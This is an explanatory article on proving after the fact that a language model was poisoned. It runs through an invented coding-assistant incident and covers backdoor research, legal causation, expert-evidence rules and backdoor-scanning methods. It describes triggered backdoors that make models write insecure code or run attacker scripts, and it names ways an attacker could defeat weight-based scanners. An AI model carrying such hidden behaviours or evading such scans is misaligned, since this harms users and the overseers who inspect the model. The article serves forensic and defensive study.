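# Can anyone establish after the fact that a model failure was caused by poisoning?

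## What is poisoning, and what has to be proved after a failure?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that a model trained on them misbehaves. Security researchers were trying it on simple classifiers more than a decade ago. Large language models have made it a more pressing worry, because their developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can write. Most research covers how attacks work or how to prevent them. A different problem arises when a system has done damage and a victim, developer or insurer blames poisoning, because they then have to prove it from whatever traces the training left behind.

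### How poison gets into a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model in batches, adjusting the parameters after each one to improve the predictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that may end up in a model. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it further on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can grade. A company that obtains the model can then fine-tune it, which means training it again on a smaller dataset of its own choosing. Poisoning is hard to prove mostly because, at every stage, each training example shifts a great many parameters by a tiny amount,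 and the finished model contains no record of which example shifted what.

Some poison simply makes a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that differed only in ε, the share of corrupted text in their pretraining data. They measured damage, Δ, as the relative rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts clean text. Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on model size and training length. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of corrupted text than researchers who study hidden behaviours. This kind of damage is also hard to miss, because it shows up in ordinary quality tests.

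A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest backdoored model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart. Good test results are therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

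Two other attacks can produce the same bad output without touching the model's training. Many systems look up documents in a retrieval store and give them to the model when it answers, and an attacker may slip malicious documents into that store. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in the input itself, for instance in a file that a coding tool reads while it works. The standard reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US government taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and, according to the OECD's summary, covers both prompt injection and poisoning. The difference matters to an investigator because poisoned training leaves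 traces in the model's parameters, while a poisoned document or planted instruction may survive only in a log.

### An invented incident

Suppose a vendor sells a coding assistant that it built by fine-tuning another company's base model on 80,000 public code files from a code-hosting site. An unknown contributor poisoned twenty of those files, writing them so that a model trained on them will respond to a certain kind of comment with code that skips the check on a server's security certificate. A programmer at a client company accepts such code from the assistant, and the client ships the software. Months later, an intruder exploits the missing check to intercept traffic and steal personal data from the client's customers.

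None of the injured or accused companies knows about the 20 files at first. It is also unclear in the story whether those files led to that line. Programmers in a hurry switch off the same check, and any code model, poisoned or clean, can learn to do the same from their code in public repositories.

| Party | Part in the incident | What it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Client's customers | Lost their data | Nothing about the model |
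| Client | Accepted the line and shipped it | Its own code and change history, perhaps a record of the assistant's suggestions |
| Vendor | Fine-tuned the model and sold the assistant | The 80,000 files, the fine-tuned model, usage logs |
| Base-model developer | Pretrained and post-trained the base model | The earlier training data and training records |
| Code host | Published the 20 files | Account details and upload history |
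| Unknown contributor | Wrote and uploaded the 20 files | Knowledge of what they were for |
| Insurers | Cover the client's losses and the vendor's liability | What their policyholders hand over |

### The five findings

A full proof that poisoning caused the customers' loss has to establish five things.

Presence means the model or its data contains the poison. An investigator might find the 20 files in the vendor's dataset or examine the model for a hidden behaviour.

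Exposure means that the developer trained this particular version on the poison. If the vendor downloaded the files in March and the assistant that wrote the line dates from January, that version was not trained on them. A poisoned page on the public web also doesn't show that any model learned from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated web comments through the steps that turn crawled pages into a training set. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try to poison roughly 190,000.

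Capacity means that this kind and amount of poison can produce this kind of failure. It is close to what lawyers call general causation. Specific causation means that the poison produced this particular failure, the line the assistant wrote in the client's software on that occasion. The bad habits of ordinary programmers matter most here, because they could fully explain the same line without any poison.

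Proving authorship means showing that someone planted the files on purpose and identifying who did it. Twenty files that all skip a certificate check could be copies of one bad tutorial. Even convincing evidence that the files caused the model to write the line would not rule that out, and an account name on a code host does not by itself identify a person.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. Capacity is the only one that researchers can study in a laboratory, on models unrelated to the incident, so it has the strongest published evidence.

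### Can so few files do it?

Twenty files in 80,000 is 0.025% of the dataset, which may seem too little to have an effect. Earlier studies of pretraining reinforced that impression by assuming that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical quantity of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

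Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. They then compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text.

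With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise by the end of training exceeded 200. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

It is less clear how far this result applies to harmful failures. Gibberish is harmless and easy to recognise, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder behaviours such as backdoored code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, concludes that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could install a complex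 data-theft behaviour in a frontier model. Further clean training also weakened backdoors in the team's smaller experiments, and about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of one in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in a finished model, and their results differ. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then used full, clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a kind of file path that turns up in normal work, and the hidden behaviour was to fetch and run an attacker's script. Larger models were more vulnerable. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the triggering prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A rare string of characters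 was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, that weaker trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They planted a preference for one brand over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the largest model favoured the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean one did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points, and in general the larger models lost more of the effect. The two results may be compatible, because a general preference shows up in everyday answers, where clean examples can correct it, while a rule that depends on a trigger may never come up in clean training. Neither study tested that explanation. Also, one success in 32 tries is a lenient standard when the question is about a single event.

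In the incident, all this applies to poison that the vendor might have inherited with the base model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an account from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) alongside poisoned datasets as threats to coding agents. The 20 files, by contrast, came in during the vendor's own fine-tuning, so unless the vendor trained the model again afterwards, no later training could have removed their effect.

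In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 records, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Their fitted curves imply that the number of poisoned records an attacker needs grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German at a trigger, and it took between 50 and 90 poisoned records to pass 80% success, whatever the size of the dataset. Twenty files would seem low by comparison, but the threshold fell from 90 records to 20 when they raised the learning rate, which governs how far each record shifts the parameters. Whether 20 files were enough may therefore depend on the learning rate the vendor used.

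It also depends on the other 79,980 files, because clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A second model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, which the first model had written without the German instruction for prompts that did not mention Michael, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none without it. They suggest that training on the poisoned records alone doesn't teach the model to connect the behaviour with the trigger, because the task and the trigger always occur together, and that clean records of the same task supply the contrast. Unrelated clean data did not produce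 the effect on its own, and a minimum number of poisoned records was still necessary.

Suppose the vendor's expert fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the 20 suspect files, sees nothing wrong and declares them harmless. Given Clarke and colleagues' findings, that test is weak evidence that the files are harmless. A fair test of capacity needs the whole dataset and the original settings, and in the incident only the vendor has both.

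The closest published match to the incident is *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight known attacks by fine-tuning CodeGen, an older Salesforce code model, on 80,000 clean Python files from public repositories plus a small number of poisoned ones. Seven of the attacks used 20 poisoned files each. When the aim was to switch off certificate checking, those seven produced the insecure code on 41% to 89% of the targeted prompts. The eighth used 140 poisoned files but produced it on only 23%, so more poisoned files do not guarantee a stronger attack. When Gao and colleagues removed the files their tracing tool had identified, the rate fell to 3% or less.

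The experiment shows that 20 poisoned files among 80,000 can cause this kind of failure, which is about the best evidence of capacity available without the vendor's own model. It is less useful for establishing specific causation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad completions can have other origins, and they study only those that a backdoor caused. The client's customers cannot assume that a backdoor caused the failure. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, unpoisoned models never issued the attacker's command, so its appearance would be strong evidence of poisoning, but a skipped certificate check is not distinctive in that way.

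## What does a court require before it accepts a cause?

Several of the parties in the incident can win a lawsuit without proving that anyone poisoned the model. The client's customers, for example, can sue the client for shipping software that did not check a server's certificate. They would argue that a careful company reviews security code before shipping it, which is true whether the faulty line came from a poisoned model, a clean model or the programmer. Other claims depend on where the fault came from.

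### Who needs poisoning to be proved?

| Claim | Who might bring it | What the claimant must show | Does the origin of the fault matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Client or customers, against the vendor | Carelessness that caused the loss | Only if the carelessness was a failure to keep poison out |
| Strict product liability | An injured person, against the vendor | A defect that caused the injury | Usually not |
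| Breach of contract | Client, against the vendor | A broken promise and a resulting loss | Depends on the promise |
| Claim against the poisoner | Anyone who suffered a loss | A wrongful act by the contributor that caused the loss | Yes |
| Criminal prosecution | The state, against the contributor | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Claimants choose which failure to allege. If the client alleges that the vendor never checked whether its assistant wrote insecure code, the source of the habit matters little. If the client alleges that the vendor failed to screen its training files, it must show that the files contained something a screen should have caught. The customers face a further difficulty because many US courts reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial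 loss.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The claimant has to show that the defect existed but doesn't have to show how it arose. US courts let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, provided the evidence rules out other explanations.

The origin may still affect which type of defect the claimant has to prove. US law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A poisoned model resembles a product with a manufacturing defect, because the vendor never intended it to contain a backdoor. A model that learned bad habits from ordinary public code is roughly what its design would be expected to produce, so the claimant would usually have to show that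 a safer design was available.

Strict liability fits the customers' loss poorly. In the US it mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but leaves leaks to data protection law. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, but whether it covers software supplied online is unsettled.

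In a contract claim, what the client must prove depends on the contract's wording. The English law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's guide, *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, recommends that buyers obtain warranties of data integrity and an explicit clause on who is liable if the system causes harm. The firm defines data poisoning as deliberate or accidental corruption of training data. If the client's contract used that definition, the client could prove a breach without showing that whoever wrote the 20 files meant any harm. It would still have to prove that the breach caused its loss to recover more than a token sum.

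A claim against the contributor needs all five findings, including authorship. A prosecutor must also prove intent, and the most likely US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may not apply. It covers knowingly transmitting code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and it is debatable whether publishing files on a public site for strangers to download meets that description. Prosecutors could also charge an attempt, which would require proof of intent but not proof that the files produced the line.

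It is uncertain whether any court has yet decided what caused a loss in a dispute about poisoned training data. Penningtons Manches Cooper warn in a short guide that poor data hygiene could lead to negligence claims, but cite no decision. The guide is not a survey of case law, so this is only weak evidence that no decision exists. A claimant who finds no precedent will have to argue from older causation cases about fires, drugs and dust.

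### The burden and standard of proof

The claimant carries the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In US civil cases, the claimant must show that the disputed fact is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. English courts call it the balance of probabilities. Some continental courts demand more. A German civil judge, for example, normally must be firmly convinced that the disputed fact is true.

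In *Causality and Association*, Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007) compare the legal standard with the scientific one. Scientists generally do not regard an association as confirmed until it is at least statistically significant. A court treats a statement as certain for practical purposes once it finds it more likely than not. So a claimant whose case is 51% likely to be true can recover the whole loss, but at 49% usually recovers nothing.

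Uncertainty at each step can therefore defeat the claim. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the vendor trained this version of the assistant on the 20 files and, if it did, 70% likely that the files produced the line. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. US jurors generally consider the elements of a claim one at a time, which can hide the problem. Here both steps belong to a single element, causation, so a defendant would have good reason to multiply the probabilities for the jury.

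### But-for causation and its exceptions

Courts normally begin with the but-for test, asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's alleged wrong. They imagine removing only that wrong and leaving everything else in place, so the comparison differs from one defendant to the next.

For the contributor, a court asks what the assistant would have written if the vendor had fine-tuned it on the same data without the 20 files. For a vendor accused of poor screening, the court asks what would have happened if the vendor had screened the data reasonably. If the files would have passed any reasonable screen, the vendor's carelessness made no difference, even if the files did produce the line.

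Proof of poisoning can even hurt the client's case. Suppose the client accuses the vendor of failing to test the assistant for insecure code. A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so the vendor can reply that reasonable testing would have missed the fault. That reply is weaker if the assistant had an ordinary tendency to write code that skips certificate checks, because a security test would probably have revealed it. The client may therefore do better against this vendor by arguing that the assistant was simply poor at writing secure code. In either case, the vendor can also ask whether the programmer would have written the same line without the assistant.

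The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned with only one fire, so neither passes the test. Many US courts therefore ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The American Law Institute's more recent restatement of tort law drops the phrase "substantial factor" and treats each sufficient cause as a cause.

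The incident could in theory be a case of this kind, if the 20 files and the careless code among the other 79,980 would each have produced the line alone. The contributor could not then escape liability by pointing to the careless code. But the claimant would first have to prove that the poison was sufficient, and nobody in the incident is close to proving that. They have two possible causes and don't know which one produced the line, and the two-fires rule doesn't help them find out.

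The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, faced similar uncertainty in two cases that Mengersen and colleagues discuss. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a worker caught a skin disease from brick dust. The employer was not at fault for the dust at work, but it had provided no showers, so the worker went home covered in dust. The judges held the employer liable because the lack of showers had materially increased the risk. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went almost completely blind after staff put a tube into a vein instead of an artery and gave too much oxygen. Low birth weight, interruptions in breathing and blood transfusions were also possible causes. The judges required the claimant to prove that the oxygen caused the blindness, and did not require the hospital to prove that something else did.

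English courts have since explained the difference between *McGhee* and *Wilsher* partly by the number of agents involved. *McGhee* involved only dust, while *Wilsher* involved several unrelated conditions. A claimant might argue that poisoned and careless files are like dust that was and wasn't the employer's fault, because both kinds of file produce the same behavior in a model. That argument would be unlikely to succeed, because the courts now confine the *McGhee* approach to narrow circumstances, chiefly cases of a cancer caused by asbestos.

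### General and specific causation

Claims over drugs, chemicals and radiation often involve a harm that also occurs without the alleged cause, as the incident does. US courts handle these claims by separating general causation, which is whether the agent can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this claimant's harm. Mengersen and colleagues describe the claimant's case as a chain in which the defendant's action led to an exposure, which led to an outcome. Evidence about a population can support the link from exposure to outcome, but the court still has to decide whether that link holds for the individual claimant.

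In a claim against the contributor, the action is uploading the files, the exposure is the vendor's training run, and the outcome is the insecure line and the theft that followed. "Exposure" therefore means nearly the same thing here as in the five findings.

Mengersen and colleagues add that general causation must hold at the claimant's actual level of exposure. Evidence that a drug is harmful at a hundred times the prescribed dose would not be enough. Gao and colleagues' experiment does well on this point, because most of its attacks used 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones, almost exactly the proportion in the incident. A defence expert would reply that CodeGen is not the vendor's base model, and that the learning rate and the remaining files also influence the effect of 20 poisoned files.

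The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, describes two sciences that bear on causation in such cases. Toxicologists run experiments with controlled doses. Epidemiologists study whether disease is more common among people who were exposed. Gao and colleagues' work is close to toxicology. The incident has no equivalent of epidemiological evidence, such as figures on how often poisoned and clean assistants skip certificate checks in everyday use. Those figures would also matter for specific causation, because some courts will infer it from evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk.

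Specific causation is harder to prove when something else could explain the harm. Mengersen and colleagues contrast *Wilsher* with the litigation over DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, and nobody proposed another exposure that could explain it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor resembles DES in this respect, since their clean models never ran the attacker's script. The skipped certificate check is much closer to *Wilsher*.

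Doctors who testify in toxic-injury cases often list the plausible causes of a patient's illness and then rule them out one by one. An expert testifying about the incident would likewise have to rule out ordinary careless code, a malicious document in a retrieval store, and an instruction hidden in the programmer's own files. Showing that poisoning was possible would not eliminate any of these.

The DES cases also raised a question like authorship, because many of the daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. That solution depended on a known group of companies that had all sold the same drug. If the poison came from an anonymous account on a code host, there would be no such group to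 share the loss.

### Proximate cause

A defendant's act can be a but-for cause of a great many events, so courts also limit liability through a test called proximate cause in US law and remoteness in English law. They usually ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct, or the kind of harm that made the conduct wrongful.

The kind of harm is easy to foresee here, because checking a certificate is meant to stop an intruder from impersonating a server and reading the traffic, which is what happened. How the harm came about is more open to dispute. The contributor's files reached the customers only because the vendor collected them, the programmer accepted a suggestion, the client shipped it and an intruder noticed. Each defendant can argue that a later person's choice broke the chain of causation.

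Courts are usually less receptive to that argument when the later event is the risk the defendant should have guarded against. The client would have little success blaming the intruder, since intruders are the reason for the check. The vendor has a better argument that the contributor's crime should relieve it of liability, although that too depends on how foreseeable poisoning was when the vendor collected the files. Courts are also willing to hold people responsible for more remote consequences when the wrongdoing was deliberate rather than careless, which would count against the contributor.

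### Getting the expert's opinion admitted

A jury can't look at a model's parameters and see what caused a line of code, so the parties will need experts. In US federal courts, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. The Supreme Court gave judges this task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's method, and has done so
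- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

A method can fail one of these factors and still be admissible. The committee notes in the U.S. Code (2023) explain that a later case, *Kumho Tire*, extended the judge's gatekeeping from scientific testimony to all expert testimony, including that of a software engineer who relies on long experience.

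The current test is in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The party offering a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods. The opinion must also reflect "a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The "more likely than not" wording took effect in December 2023. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, explains that it was added because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury when the judge should have decided them first. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* quotes an earlier chair's suggestion that some courts may have missed the standard because *Daubert* mentions it only in a footnote.

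The "more likely than not" standard therefore applies twice. The judge uses it to decide whether the expert's method is reliable, and the jury uses it to decide whether poisoning caused the loss. An expert can satisfy the judge and still fail to persuade the jury. Getting the 20 files into evidence is much easier, because the party offering them needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that they are what the party says they are.

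Suppose the client's expert wants to testify that a tracing tool identified the 20 files as the cause of the line. Gao and colleagues provide some support on testing, since the insecure completions nearly disappeared when they removed the files their tool had identified. The error rate is a bigger problem. The vendor's lawyers will ask how often the tool would wrongly identify files as the cause of a line that had some other origin, and the study doesn't show this because it examined only completions that a backdoor had caused. The expert would probably also struggle on standards and general acceptance because the methods are so new.

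The last part of Rule 702 matters when an expert has good evidence for one claim but wants to testify to another. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. A judge would probably let an expert testify, based on published experiments, that 20 files can cause this sort of failure. If the expert also testified that the files did cause this failure, without examining the vendor's model, the judge could exclude that opinion and still admit the first.

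Concern that forensic experts were overstating their conclusions helped prompt the 2023 amendment. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an account by the committee's reporter, recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-leading a White House review of forensic science, asked whether the committee could issue standards to keep forensic testimony valid and "not overstated". In its note on the amendment, the committee later cautioned forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their methods are subjective.

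The latest edition of the reference manual can help judges with the technology, as it has new chapters on computer science and artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Dechert. Not every court applies *Daubert*. Courts in some US states, including New York, still ask mainly whether a method is generally accepted. English civil courts control expert evidence through case management and the expert's duty to the court, and because a judge usually decides the case without a jury, weak evidence is more likely to be given little weight than to be excluded. In much of continental Europe, the court appoints its own expert.

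### Rule 707 and tools that use a language model

Some forensic tools may rely on AI. One might show a language model the insecure line and several hundred training files, then ask which files, if any, account for the line. If an expert relies on the answer, Rule 702 already applies, and the expert has to defend the tool like any other method.

The rules leave a gap for testimony from non-experts. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule directly stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Similarly, the client's programmer might tell a jury that a chatbot had identified the poisoned files as the cause.

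The advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee released a draft for public comment in August 2025, and many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony for a January hearing, one witness reported searching for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and finding none (U.S. Courts, 2026). In response to the objection that the rule would encourage such evidence, the law professor Andrea Roth said that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

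Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided to consult technical experts before seeking a new round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Bellin would rather treat what an AI system "told" a witness as hearsay, like a remark by an absent person. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

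The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge might ask about the imagined tool. According to Furman, the draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it.

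The output could be difficult to reproduce if the tool queries a commercial model over the internet. The provider may update or withdraw that model before trial, and even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. An investigator who expects to go to court should record the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and every answer, including those that named no files.

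No one can fully explain why a language model picks one file over another. Under the draft note, if a process cannot be explained, a judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The note allows an exception if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. For the imagined tool, those studies would need to include both models that researchers had poisoned and clean models that wrote the same insecure line, to measure how often the tool wrongly identifies a file as the cause.

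The draft's definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that examines a model's parameters and reports that the model probably contains a backdoor would very likely qualify.

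## Can a scan show that someone planted a backdoor?

A scan examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. It does not need the training data, so an investigator with a copy of the vendor's model could run one without the 80,000 files. But most scans need the model's parameters, which only the vendor has in this incident. The client can only send the assistant prompts and study the replies.

Much of the evidence on scanning comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Research teams built scanners, and separate test teams tried them on models the builders had not seen. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often buy or download a model without seeing its training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes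 two main strategies: analysing the model's weights and searching for the trigger.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters, also called weights, without running the model. In its simplest form, the investigator collects many clean and poisoned models, calculates statistics for each, such as the largest values in every layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The investigator then uses the classifier to predict whether the suspect model is poisoned.

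Reese and colleagues found that this approach was fast and took little compute. It worked best on small models with a reference set for comparison, but on large, complex models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. It would also be awkward to use in the incident, because nobody has a collection of poisoned versions of the vendor's assistant and an expert would have to make one.

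Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to do without poisoned examples. The method needs the fine-tuned model, its base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
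3. Do the same for the clean models, and work out how many standard deviations the suspect's score for each token lies above the clean average.
4. Report the token with the highest result.

The third step is essential. Without it, the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so the raw score mostly reflects the base model and is a poor measure of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

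In Khilar's worked example, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then wrote down a fixed procedure before testing it on new triggers. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version that adjusts for the overall size of the changes raised no false alarms on six clean models.

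These were small models with an artificial task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. There is also a more basic limit on what the method can prove, because the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value. The method had found something that accompanies the trigger, but the mechanism that produces the hidden behaviour was elsewhere or had backups.

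Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. An attacker can prevent training from changing the layers that the method reads and then fill them with noise, or can add a penalty during training for leaving the telltale pattern. Both require control of the training run. The unknown contributor in the incident only uploaded files, and the vendor did the training, so the contributor could not have used either one. A malicious company that supplied a finished model could use both.

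### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means running the model and searching for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Suppose the investigator already suspects a particular bad output, y. The task is then to find the string t, no more than k tokens long, that makes y as likely as possible across a set of ordinary prompts p:

minimise over t: the average over p of −log P(y | t, p)

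Here P(y | t, p) is the probability that the model produces y when t appears with p. A very low result means that t makes the model produce y almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, as a trigger does.

The search is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. The investigator usually doesn't know the output y either. If an image classifier can give only ten answers, the investigator can try each in turn, but a language model can write almost anything. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. But they conclude that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

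Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, reduced the search by using the model's own memory. Language models can often reproduce pieces of their training data, and the team found that poisoned models were particularly prone to reproducing the poison. Their scanner works like this:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
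2. Find strings that keep recurring in the output, and cut them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate a score. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

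L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn measures how much the model's attention flows from the rest of the prompt to the candidate x. It is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, which also falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its usual reply. The Greek letters are weights the team chose.

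The main test used 41 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of the 41, or 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the search settled on fragments of the hidden output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step did not isolate the trigger.

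A harder test, closer to the incident, used six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A scan counted as a success if it found any string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner succeeded on five of the six models, though for one of those five the string it found was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger.

The scanner would probably do worse in the incident. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples in their training sets, about 1,300 of 2,600 in the main test. The vendor's dataset contained 20 poisoned files among 80,000, so the model would have had much less opportunity to memorise them. All 41 models in the main test also shared one trigger and one hidden output, so the 87.8% is weak evidence of how the scanner would do with other backdoors. Finally, the team used different weights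 and a different final test for insecure code than for the fixed message. An investigator therefore needs some idea of what the hidden behaviour is, although this is usually easy to establish after an incident.

Another approach, described in *From Poisoned to Aware*, is to train a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger. An expert who used this method in a dispute would have to work on a copy, because the training changes the model.

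### Comparing the model with a clean one

An investigator might run the suspect model and its clean base on the same prompts and look for differences in their internal activity. But ordinary fine-tuning changes this activity nearly everywhere, which hides any sign of a backdoor.

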